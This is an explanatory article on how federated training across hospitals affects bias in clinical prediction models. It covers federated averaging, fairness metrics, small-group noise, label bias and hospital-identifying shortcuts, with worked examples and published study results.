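# Does federated learning across hospitals reduce or amplify bias in clinical models?

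## How hospitals train a model together and how bias is measured

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data held by several separate owners, which in medicine are usually hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patient records and sends the copy's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to a central server. The server combines the parameters into one shared model, and the records never leave the hospital. Most medical models trained this way are clinical prediction models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying during a hospital stay or the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia.

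The main attraction of federated learning is a larger sample. The United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, yet even California, the state with the most, saw only about 10% of them (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, 2026). For a rare disease, there may be no single hospital with enough patients to train an accurate model.

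Researchers disagree about what federated learning does to bias, meaning differences in how well a model works for different patients. Pandl, Leiser and colleagues (2025) describe both views in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning*. Some expect the shared model to serve minority patients better, because records from many hospitals should cover a more varied population. *Efficacy of federated learning on genomic data* makes this case for genetics, where most data come from people of European descent and a federation could bring in smaller datasets from other ancestries. Others worry that combining models adds bias because hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and labeling practices. A shared model might then work well at most hospitals and badly at the few that mainly treat minority patients. Researchers usually call these differences between hospitals heterogeneity,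 and papers also describe the data as "non-IID", short for "not independent and identically distributed".

Both expectations can be right about the same model. It might have a smaller gap between patient groups than the models that hospitals could train alone, but a larger one than a model trained on all the records in one place. The answer therefore depends largely on which models researchers compare and which gap they measure.

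### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed it at Google for mobile phones, to train models on people's photos and typing without collecting either. A phone federation can have a vast number of participants, called clients, that drop in and out, while a medical one typically has between 2 and 100, with reliable connections. Hospitals use largely the same algorithm. The review *Safeguarding biomedical AI* still treats it as the baseline for biomedical work but notes that it performs worse on heterogeneous data.

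Suppose that the hospitals hold n records in all, and that hospital k holds nₖ of them. Let Fₖ(w) be the average loss, a measure of prediction error, of a model with parameters w on hospital k's records. FedAvg looks for the parameters that minimize

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × Fₖ(w)

A hospital with 40% of the records thus has 40% of the weight. The weighted sum of the hospitals' losses equals the average loss over all n records, which a model trained on the combined records would also minimize, so large hospitals dominate in both cases.

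Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server sends the current shared parameters to the hospitals. With phones, it picks a random fraction of the clients each time; with a handful of hospitals, all of them can take part in every round.
2. Each hospital makes one or more passes through its own records in small batches. After each batch it adjusts its copy in the direction that lowers its own loss.
3. Each hospital returns its adjusted parameters to the server.
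4. The server averages the copies, giving hospital k's copy the weight nₖ/n. The average is the shared model for the next round.

A toy model with one parameter shows the arithmetic. Hospital 1 has 800 patients, of whom 10% died, and hospital 2 has 200 patients, of whom 30% died. The model predicts the same risk of death for everyone, starting at 0.20. Each round of training moves each hospital's copy halfway toward the death rate at that hospital. In the first round, hospital 1 returns 0.15 and hospital 2 returns 0.25, and the server computes 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.17. The next round gives 0.155. After enough rounds, the shared prediction settles at 0.14, the death rate among all 1,000 patients.

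The prediction of 0.14 is close to the true rate at hospital 1 but less than half the true rate at hospital 2. The error arises because a single prediction is fitted to two different hospitals, and hospital 1 has four times as many patients. Averaging does not cause it, since a model trained on the combined records would also predict 0.14. A more complex model could do better if the records included whatever makes hospital 2's patients sicker.

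Federated training does not always produce the same model as centralized training. The two match if each hospital takes a single step per round, using all its records at once, because the weighted average of the copies is then exactly what one step of centralized training would produce. But this needs a great many rounds. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 by letting clients take many steps between averages. During those steps, each copy moves toward the best model for its own hospital, which researchers call client drift, and the average of the drifted copies may not be the best shared model. The errors cancel in the toy example, but they may not in a neural network, and McMahan and colleagues warn that averaging a network's parameters could in principle produce an arbitrarily bad model.

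"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data", which introduced FedAvg, reports a test that trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed poorly when the two networks had started from different random parameters. When they had started from the same parameters, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg starts from a common model. Both sets of images were random samples from one source, though, so the test is weak evidence about hospitals whose patients differ.

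### Three ways to train and two effects

Researchers need a baseline to judge how federated learning affects bias. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) uses two. In local training, which the paper calls standalone training, each hospital or other client trains a model on only its own data. In centralized training, one model learns from all the clients' data, gathered in one place.

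Local training is the realistic alternative for a hospital that is deciding whether to join a federation. But moving from local to federated training changes two things at once, since the model learns from more patients and also learns through a different algorithm. The centralized model separates them. Let G stand for any gap in performance, measured in the same way for all three:

G(federated) − G(local) = [G(centralized) − G(local)] + [G(federated) − G(centralized)]

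The first bracket is the pooling effect, the change that comes from having more data. The second is the averaging effect, the change that comes from the federated algorithm. A negative number means that the gap shrank. The equation is true by definition, but it is only informative if the researchers gave the three models the same design, tested them on the same patients, and tuned them with equal care. A badly tuned federated model would make the averaging effect look harmful.

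Chang and Shokri trained models to predict income from US census records, with 51 clients (the 50 states and Puerto Rico), and measured the gap between racial groups on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over clients, the gap was 0.506 with local training, 0.478 with centralized training and 0.514 with FedAvg. The pooling effect is therefore −0.028 and the averaging effect +0.036, for a total change of +0.008. Comparing only the local and federated models would show almost no change, even though more data may have narrowed the gap and FedAvg widened it again. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard deviations over five training runs ranged from 0.013 to 0.026, which is nearly as large as the effects.

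Real federations can seldom do this calculation, because hospitals federate when they cannot put their records in one place. The centralized baseline exists mainly in simulations, where researchers divide a dataset they already hold among invented or actual sites. When researchers have both models, overall performance is often close. In *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression*, both versions of a logistic regression (a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) had a C-statistic, a measure of ranking accuracy, of 64.6%. The centralized version detected 57.4% of true cases and the federated one detected 58.6%. In *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, a federated linear regression performed identically to the centralized one.

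Close overall agreement is a good sign for accuracy but weak evidence about bias. If a group accounts for 5% of all cases, a 20-percentage-point drop in that group's detection rate would lower the overall rate by only one point.

### Measures of performance and of gaps

Research on bias in federated learning covers two kinds of gap in model performance. A group gap is a difference between patient groups, such as those defined by sex, race or age. A hospital gap is a difference between hospitals. Papers on federated learning often call the absence of a hospital gap "client fairness", so a study can report progress on fairness without having examined race or sex. Mir, Abbas and Lee (2026), in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, reviewed 38 studies published between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 19 addressed fairness between clients and 22 addressed fairness between patient groups. Only four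 examined groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as older Black women.

Each gap is a difference in a measure of performance. Most clinical models produce a risk score, and the hospital sets a threshold above which the model flags the patient. Moving the threshold changes two of these measures. The **true positive rate**, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and the **false positive rate** is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags.

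The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is also written AUROC, and for yes-or-no outcomes it equals the C-statistic. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so equal AUCs do not guarantee equal care. For example, if a model ranks patients equally well within groups A and B but gives everyone in group B a score that is 0.1 too low, the AUC is the same in both groups, but the model misses more of group B's cases at a common threshold. The choice of measure can also change which training method looks better. In the survey study, one federated model had lower accuracy than its centralized counterpart but a higher AUC (0.79 against 0.75).

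Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the criterion that many fairness studies now use. A model satisfies equalized odds if its true positive rate is the same in every group and its false positive rate is also the same in every group. The weaker condition of equal opportunity covers the true positive rate only. To turn equalized odds into a number, Chang and Shokri take the largest difference between any two groups in either rate:

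equalized odds difference = max over groups a, a′ and outcomes y of |P(flag | group a, outcome y) − P(flag | group a′, outcome y)|

If the true positive rates are 0.85 and 0.75 and the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.25, the equalized odds difference is 0.15, which comes from false alarms. Missed diagnoses could have produced the same figure, and they are usually far more harmful. A clinician would therefore want to know which type of error produced the difference, but a study that reports only the combined number leaves this out.

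Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of every group, whether or not those patients have the condition. This fits medicine poorly, because disease rates often differ between groups. If 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, a model that makes no mistakes has a demographic parity gap of 10 percentage points and an equalized odds difference of zero. Hardt and colleagues object more generally that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor and can accept a model that picks the right people in one group and the wrong people in another, as long as the percentages match. Papers on clinical models still report demographic parity, but a larger gap does not necessarily mean worse treatment for anyone.

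### When a smaller gap means worse care

A model can close all of these gaps by getting worse. For example, a model that never flags anyone has a true positive rate of zero in every group and satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues note this problem, and *OxEnsemble* (2025) raises it for medical imaging, where the condition of interest is often rare, so such a model can still look accurate.

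Less extreme versions are more dangerous because they are harder to spot. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the problem "levelling down" and describe an imaginary system for predicting lung cancer that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers first change the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point the false alarms become unacceptable, but a gap in detection rates remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". This change makes the detection rates equal, but it leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

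Many correction methods unintentionally worsen performance for the better-served group while improving it for the other. A method that must equalize two rates while losing as little accuracy as possible will change the least certain predictions in both groups, because changing those loses the least accuracy. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that, in practice, the methods that achieved equalized odds did so by worsening performance for all groups.

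Judging FedAvg by gaps alone can mislead in the same way, even though FedAvg does not try to equalize anything. The table gives invented true positive rates for a local model and two possible federated models.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap | Worst-group performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Federated, first case | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Federated, second case | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

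Measured by the gap between groups, federated learning more than doubles the bias in the first example and removes it in the second. Yet the model finds many more cases in both groups in the first example, and fewer in both in the second. The first pattern could plausibly occur at hospitals with little data, whose local models may be too weak to serve any group well. *FairLLaVA* (2026) similarly reports that several AI models that interpret chest X-rays had small gaps between groups but performed substantially worse overall than the best models.

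The last column of the table gives the usual remedy, worst-group performance, which is the model's performance for the group it serves least well. Harming the other groups cannot improve it. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* also argues that developers can always turn a model with the best possible worst-group performance into one with equal performance by degrading the other groups, but that the reverse conversion is much harder. Worst-group performance does not show whether the best-served group's advantage is growing, so a study needs to report the gap as well, and ideally the rate for each group.

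### Gaps within hospitals and gaps overall

Researchers can measure the gap between patient groups within each hospital (local fairness) or across all patients in the federation (global fairness). A model can have no gap by one measure and a large gap by the other.

Suppose that a model detects 90% of cases in both group A and group B at hospital 1, and 60% of cases in both groups at hospital 2. Neither hospital has a group gap. But 80% of group A's cases are at hospital 1, and only 20% of group B's are. The overall detection rates are then

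- group A: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84
- group B: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66

Across the two hospitals, the model misses 16% of group A's cases and 34% of group B's. This 18-point gap arises because the model's miss rate is 30 points higher at one hospital, and the share of group B treated there is 60 points higher than the share of group A (30 × 0.6 = 18). Within each hospital, the model misses the same share of both groups' cases, so an audit at either one would not show the gap.

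The reverse can also happen. For example, hospital 1 might detect 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, while hospital 2 detects 60% in group A and 90% in group B. If each group's cases are split evenly between the hospitals, the overall detection rate is 75% for both groups, so the federation looks fair even though each hospital has a 30-point gap.

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, give this a general form. They measure disparity by mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, that a model's prediction reveals about a person's group. The overall disparity is I(Z; Ŷ), where Z is the group and Ŷ the prediction. The local disparity is I(Z; Ŷ | S), the same quantity once the client S is known. Each is the sum of two parts:

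- overall disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity
- local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity

Unique disparity is unequal treatment that appears both locally and overall. Redundant disparity arises when the prediction depends on the client and most of the client's population is from one group, as in the 84% and 66% example. In one of the paper's illustrations, 90% of one bank's customers are women and 90% of another's are men, and a model approves every loan at the mostly male bank and none at the mostly female bank. The local disparity is zero, but the overall disparity is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Masked disparity arises when opposite local gaps cancel in the total.

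Hamman and Dutta also prove that correcting disparities within each client cannot guarantee overall fairness, because redundant disparity remains. In the first example, adjusting the model between groups A and B inside hospital 2 would not help, because it already treats them alike there. Group B needs the model to work better at hospital 2. *GLOCALFAIR* (2024) starts from the same observation and tries to reduce both kinds of gap together.

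The local gap matters more to a hospital, which is responsible for how the model treats its own patients. A health authority would care more about the overall gap, because it would want to know whether group B's cancers go undetected across the region. Chang and Shokri report local gaps averaged over clients, while many other studies report overall gaps, so two papers can reach opposite conclusions about federated learning without contradicting each other.

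### Small groups make gaps look larger

Every measured rate is an estimate from a limited number of patients, and a true positive rate is calculated only from those with the condition. If the rate is p and the group has m cases, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/m). With 20 deaths in a group and a true positive rate of 0.7, it is √(0.21/20), or about 0.10, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.50 to 0.90. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 525 deaths, or 5,250 patients from that group at a death rate of 10%.

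Few hospitals have such numbers for their minority patients. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example on acute kidney injury in which a standard formula recommends at least 511 patients for developing a model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients, 40 Black patients, 18 Hispanic patients and 13 Asian patients, and only some of these patients would have the condition. *One Size Fits None* (2025) predicted deaths and found very wide confidence intervals for many of the smaller groups.

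Chance errors tend to inflate the measured gap, because it is counted as positive whichever group does better. If a model works equally well for two groups with 20 deaths each, the measured gap will still average about 0.12. With five such groups, the difference between the highest and lowest rates will average about 0.24. The more groups a study compares, and the smaller they are, the more biased its model will appear. This probably accounts for some of the very large racial gap in Chang and Shokri's income models. They used 2,000 test records per client to reduce noise, but the gap is a maximum over several racial groups, some of which are small in many states.

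*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six common ways of summarizing differences between groups and found that all of them exaggerate those differences. The measured variance between groups exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so researchers can estimate the excess and subtract it. The usual way to compute confidence intervals, resampling the data many times (the bootstrap), does not solve the problem by itself because resampling adds more noise. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, nominal 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance never contained the correct value of zero. After correction for both sources of noise, more than 99% did. On real census records, the uncorrected method indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included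 zero.

The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that fails a significance test as no gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how large a group must be for a test to detect unequal treatment, measured by the share of each group that receives a positive prediction. If a model gives 90% of the population a negative prediction, the test cannot show that a group of fewer than 35 people is disadvantaged, even if every member receives a negative prediction.

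Noise also distorts comparisons between training methods. Suppose that local models have a true gap of 0.20 and federated learning removes it entirely. With 20 deaths per group, the average measured gap would fall from about 0.21 to about 0.12, so federated learning would appear to remove only part of the gap. Averaging the gaps from many hospitals does not help, because noise inflates the measured gap at each one.

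Ellrott and colleagues recommend that federations calculate performance for each site and each subgroup, with confidence intervals to show the uncertainty. Hospitals can also reduce that uncertainty by adding up their counts of cases and detected cases for each group. Twenty hospitals with 20 deaths per group would have a combined 400 per group, and the gap that appears by chance alone would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.03. However, the combined counts give the overall gap, which also reflects which hospitals each group attends.

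## Why more varied patient data might reduce bias, and when it does not

The argument that federated learning should reduce bias is mostly about the pooling effect, the change that comes from having more data. Researchers can therefore test this argument without federated training, by combining several hospitals' records in one place.

### What more patients can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proved that a model's error rate for any group of patients is the sum of three parts:

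- Noise is the error that the best possible model would still make with the variables it has. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no model can be right about both.
- Variance is the error that comes from training on one particular sample of patients. Another sample from the same hospital would produce a different model, and with small samples the models can differ a lot.
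- Model bias is the error of a model that does not suit the group, such as a straight-line model of a risk that rises steeply only after age 80. "Bias" here is a statistical term for error that would persist with unlimited data.

The gap between groups A and B is then

gap = |[noise(A) − noise(B)] + [variance(A) − variance(B)] + [model bias(A) − model bias(B)]|

More patients from the same population directly reduce only the variance. Hospitals can reduce noise by recording new variables that help predict the outcome. Developers can reduce model bias by choosing a better-suited model, and a larger dataset helps indirectly by letting them train a more flexible one.

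Small groups usually have the most variance, so they usually gain the most from extra data. But extra data can still widen the gap in error rates, because the group with more variance may have less noise. For example, group A might have noise of 0.10 and variance of 0.02, while the smaller group B has 0.06 of each. With no model bias, both groups have an error rate of 0.12. Unlimited data would remove the variance and lower the rates to 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B, so both groups would improve but a gap of 0.04 would open between them.

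Chen and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in false negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Their fitted curves suggest that this gap would settle at about 0.04 with unlimited data. The curves also suggest that the gap in false positive rates would settle at about 0.08, roughly its level with the full training set, so more data would barely reduce it.

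Chen and colleagues predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Error fell in all five ethnic groups as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. Yet the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, even though they made up 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups. The researchers suggest that developers respond to such differences by collecting more variables as well as more records.

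An example shows how much pooling helps a small group. Five similar hospitals each have 2,000 majority patients and 40 minority patients, and half of each group develops a complication. The table gives the standard error of the estimated complication rate.

| | One hospital | Five hospitals pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, majority | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Standard error, minority | 0.079 | 0.035 |
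| Minority share of records | 2% | 2% |

One hospital's estimate for the minority would typically be off by about eight percentage points, and the pooled estimate by less than four. Pooling divides both groups' standard errors by the square root of five, so the minority's error, which starts larger, falls by more percentage points.

Pooling does not change the minority's share of the data, because all five hospitals have the same mix of patients. If the average loss is similar in both groups, the minority contributes about 2% of the training loss before and after pooling. With 50 majority patients for every minority patient, a change that lowers the majority's average loss by 0.001 reduces the total training loss as long as it raises the minority's average loss by less than 0.05. Pooling alone does not alter this tradeoff, which matters when one model cannot fit both groups well.

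Developers can give minority patients more weight, but with only 40 of them, the model would depend heavily on a few records. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) warn in *Representation Matters* that large weights on a severely underrepresented group can make the estimated loss highly variable. In their experiments, reweighting helped, but less than a training set with a better mix of groups. Pooling would make reweighting safer, since the weights would apply to 200 patients rather than 40.

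Rolf and colleagues also propose a formula for how a group's error falls with more data:

error ≈ a/mᵖ + b/nᵠ + c

Here m is the number of records from the group, n is the number from all groups, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The second term accounts for what the model learns about the group from other groups' records, and c is a floor that more data cannot lower. Pooling the five hospitals multiplies both m and n by five. If the four partner hospitals had no minority patients, n would still grow but m would stay at 40, so the minority would gain only through the second term.

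### Learning about patients a hospital rarely sees

A second reason to expect a benefit is that real hospitals have different mixes of patients. A hospital with almost no patients from some group could learn about them from hospitals that treat many. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) make this argument for federated learning in *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*. A review of studies from 2015 to 2019 shows why more varied data is needed. It found that the data for medical imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states contributed none (cited in Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023, *AI pitfalls and what not to do*).

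The eICU database, a public collection of US intensive-care records, gives an idea of how much one hospital could gain from pooling data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) lists patient numbers for the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. Black patients accounted for 42 of the 2,529 stays at hospital 199, but for 1,352 of the 2,580 at hospital 443 and 5,187 across all 12. Pooling would also increase the number of stays by Asian patients available to hospital 199 from 3 to 306, but at a death rate of 5–10%, a model would still have only 15 to 30 deaths to learn from.

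Records from other hospitals help only if their patients resemble the local ones. In the five-hospital example, suppose the true complication rate among minority patients is 50% at the first hospital and 40% at the other four. The pooled estimate then averages 42%, eight percentage points too low for the first hospital. Its typical error, including both this offset and chance, is 8.7 points, slightly worse than the 7.9 points the first hospital gets from its own 40 patients.

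Pooling stops helping the minority when the first hospital differs from the others by about nine percentage points, but it stops helping the majority at about 1.3 points because the hospital's own estimate for them is already precise. Small groups can therefore benefit even when hospitals differ quite a lot, and the same pooled data could improve a hospital's predictions for its minority patients while worsening them for everyone else.

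*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that pooling data narrows group gaps in practice. The researchers trained one neural network on each of three public chest X-ray datasets and a fourth on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The gap in true positive rate between men and women, averaged over diagnoses, was 0.045 for the network trained on the combined data and between 0.062 and 0.190 for the other three. The gap between age groups was 0.215 for the network trained on the combined data and between 0.245 and 0.413 for the others.

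This comparison probably overstates the benefit. The combined model predicted only the eight labels that the three datasets shared, while the other models predicted 14, and each model had its own test set. The largest gaps came from the smallest dataset, in which only 1% of patients were over 80. Its age gap for emphysema was 1.00, the largest possible value, which suggests that some age group had very few cases. A larger test set would have narrowed such gaps even without a better model. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, an overlapping team (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) again examined three datasets and a multi-source one. They found that the models consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients.

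A group's share of the data also doesn't reliably indicate how well a model performs for that group. *CheXclusion* tested 33 correlations between a group's share of the patients with each diagnosis and its true positive rate relative to other groups, and only six were statistically significant. One explanation, from *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), is that the effect of a group's share depends on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation of the data, so the share matters a great deal for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

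### Labels that are wrong everywhere

These arguments assume that the records are right about who was ill. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude biased labels from their analysis, but such labels are common in medicine because hospitals find many diseases only by testing for them. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) points out that developers often label untested patients as healthy. If clinicians test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the records will miss more of that group's cases, and a model may learn to underestimate the group's risk. Clinicians who follow the model would then test the group even less.

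Pooling cannot correct this if every hospital has the same problem. Suppose an infection affects 10% of patients in groups A and B, but clinicians everywhere test 90% of the infected patients in group A and only 70% of those in group B. The recorded rates are then 9% and 7%. With 200 patients from group B, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 3.5% to 10.5% and include the true rate. With 20,000 patients, it would run from 6.6% to 7.4%, so the extra data would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Testing the model on the same records would not reveal the problem, because failing to predict an untested infection would be counted as a correct prediction.

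If only some hospitals test the two groups unequally, also training on records from hospitals that test them equally can bring the estimate for group B closer to the true rate.

Some evidence suggests that racial differences in testing are similar across hospitals. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and white emergency patients at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. White patients were more likely to have a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points in Boston and 2.0 in Ann Arbor. They were also more likely to have a blood culture, which detects bloodstream infections, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Black patients, however, were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage, by 2.1 and 2.2 points. Combining the two hospitals'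 records would leave these differences in place.

The differences are small, however, and fewer tests do not necessarily mean more missed disease. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) also found that Black patients were less likely than white patients to get related tests, in 3.7 million US emergency encounters for complaints such as chest and abdominal pain. The paper suggests that white patients may be getting more unnecessary tests. If so, the labels could still be accurate, because untested patients who are healthy are correctly labeled healthy.

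Even when undertesting misses cases, it does not necessarily create a performance gap. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove that it creates no gap when both groups have the same distribution of recorded characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics. The model then cannot distinguish the groups, so the missing cases lower the predicted risk equally for both. Chang and colleagues consider this situation unlikely in practice.

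A poor choice of outcome has similar consequences. Gichoya and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm that used healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. It referred fewer Black patients to extra care than similarly sick white patients, because Black patients were less likely to seek or receive care and so cost less. A federation that trains one model needs a common definition of the outcome, so a flawed definition would affect every member.

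### Models that recognize the hospital

Pooling can also introduce an error that no hospital's own data would produce. In MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, 6.8% of chest X-rays have a pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in Chest X-ray8, from the US National Institutes of Health. If developers combine the two, an image from the Boston hospital is about five times as likely to have the label. A model can therefore lower its training loss by using an image's source to predict the label, which researchers call a shortcut. This would lower the loss in federated averaging too, since the hospitals' weighted losses add up to the pooled loss.

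Neural networks can easily recognize where a medical image came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) found that they could identify the hospital with high accuracy in a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that a network could tell four public datasets apart almost perfectly.

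Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested whether adding a second hospital's data harms diagnosis. They used four public chest X-ray datasets, treating each as a hospital, and nine labels, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. For each of the 108 combinations of a label and an ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the first hospital's images and another on both hospitals' images. They tested both models on patients from both hospitals and recorded each model's lowest accuracy across four groups: patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

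Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 combinations (43%), even though two of the four test groups came from that hospital. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the first hospital's, so that the training data was more varied but no larger, accuracy fell in 51% of combinations.

The errors suggest that the models used the shortcut. A model that guesses whether a patient has the disease from the hospital alone will be right about sick patients where the disease is common and healthy patients where it is rare, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 harmful combinations, accuracy rose for the patients whom the shortcut gets right and fell for those it gets wrong. Compton and colleagues also found that networks trained only to detect disease had encoded enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly,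 even for hospitals absent from their training data. A network trained to identify the hospital from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the center of the image was right 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The harm varied by disease. Extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but rarely helped with pneumonia, which is harder. For most diseases, the results were worse when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the first. This may be partly because adding a hospital with few cases tends to lower risk scores overall, so more sick patients fall below a fixed threshold and are missed.

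One remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. This improved the result in 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but the two-hospital model then beat the one-hospital model in only 33 of them. Balancing also worsened the result in 26 of the 61 combinations where pooling had not done harm, probably because it discarded useful images.

Compton and colleagues measured gaps between hospitals and between sick and healthy patients, but did not compare patients by race, sex or age. A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut can still produce an overall gap between such groups if one group mostly attends hospitals where the disease is rare, because the model will miss more cases there. Ethnicity does vary by hospital in practice. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, a study of tumor slides from more than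 3,000 patients in a pooled US cancer archive, found that visual traces of the site that supplied each slide biased measured accuracy and could also reveal patients' ethnicity.

Developers who train a model on tables of clinical data can choose whether to include the hospital as a variable. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a project to predict antibiotic resistance, compared pooled training at four sites with and without this variable, and its publicly released models omit it. Omitting the variable from an image model would achieve little, because the image itself identifies the hospital.

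### Adding hospitals to intensive-care models

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) ran a similar test on the 12 large eICU hospitals. They used data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether patients would die, with 1,500 training stays and 400 test stays per hospital. They then added a second hospital's 1,500 stays to the training data and measured how performance changed at the first hospital. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

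The choice of partner hospital mattered more than the amount of data. Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish two hospitals' records and used its scores to measure how different the hospitals were. At hospital 199, a model trained on local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it unchanged. Differences in racial makeup did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer between hospitals.

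Adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups at hospital 443 from 0.329 to 0.050 and raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. But at hospital 199, the same strategy widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448 and lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues attribute the wider gap to small samples, which is very plausible. A random sample of 400 stays from hospital 199 would include about seven by Black patients, so one more wrong prediction would lower that group's accuracy by 14 points. The improvement at hospital 443 may be no more reliable, since some groups there were also tiny.

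In their 2026 follow-up, Tan and colleagues looked at group accuracy more systematically, starting with 1,000 stays from each hospital and adding 1,000 from another. At hospital 458, every addition improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly every one reduced it for patients in the "other" category. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the best, median and worst additions.

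| Added hospital | Black patients | Other patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2% | +6.1% | +2.3% |
| Median | +0.6% | +1.2% | +0.7% |
| Worst | −4.1% | −3.4% | −3.4% |

The median changes are well within their margins of error. The best and worst rows exaggerate how much the choice of hospital matters, because Tan and colleagues chose those additions after seeing the results, and chance alone would produce some spread. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because most intensive-care patients survive.

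Tan and colleagues tested three ways of choosing which hospitals to add: those with the highest share of patients from the group they wanted to help, those with the most patients from that group, and those whose patients in the group were most similar to the target hospital's. None of these reliably predicted an improvement for the group. Accuracy tended to improve when the model's predicted death rate for the group moved closer to the actual rate. This is partly true by definition, since a model that predicts too many or too few deaths must be making errors. It is also hard to use in advance, because a hospital must first train the model on the added data and test it on its own patients.

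## How averaging across unlike hospitals can add bias

When pooling records would narrow a gap between patient groups, federated training may not narrow it as much. The federated model can differ from a centralized one because of client drift, or because some hospitals miss training rounds or do not record every variable.

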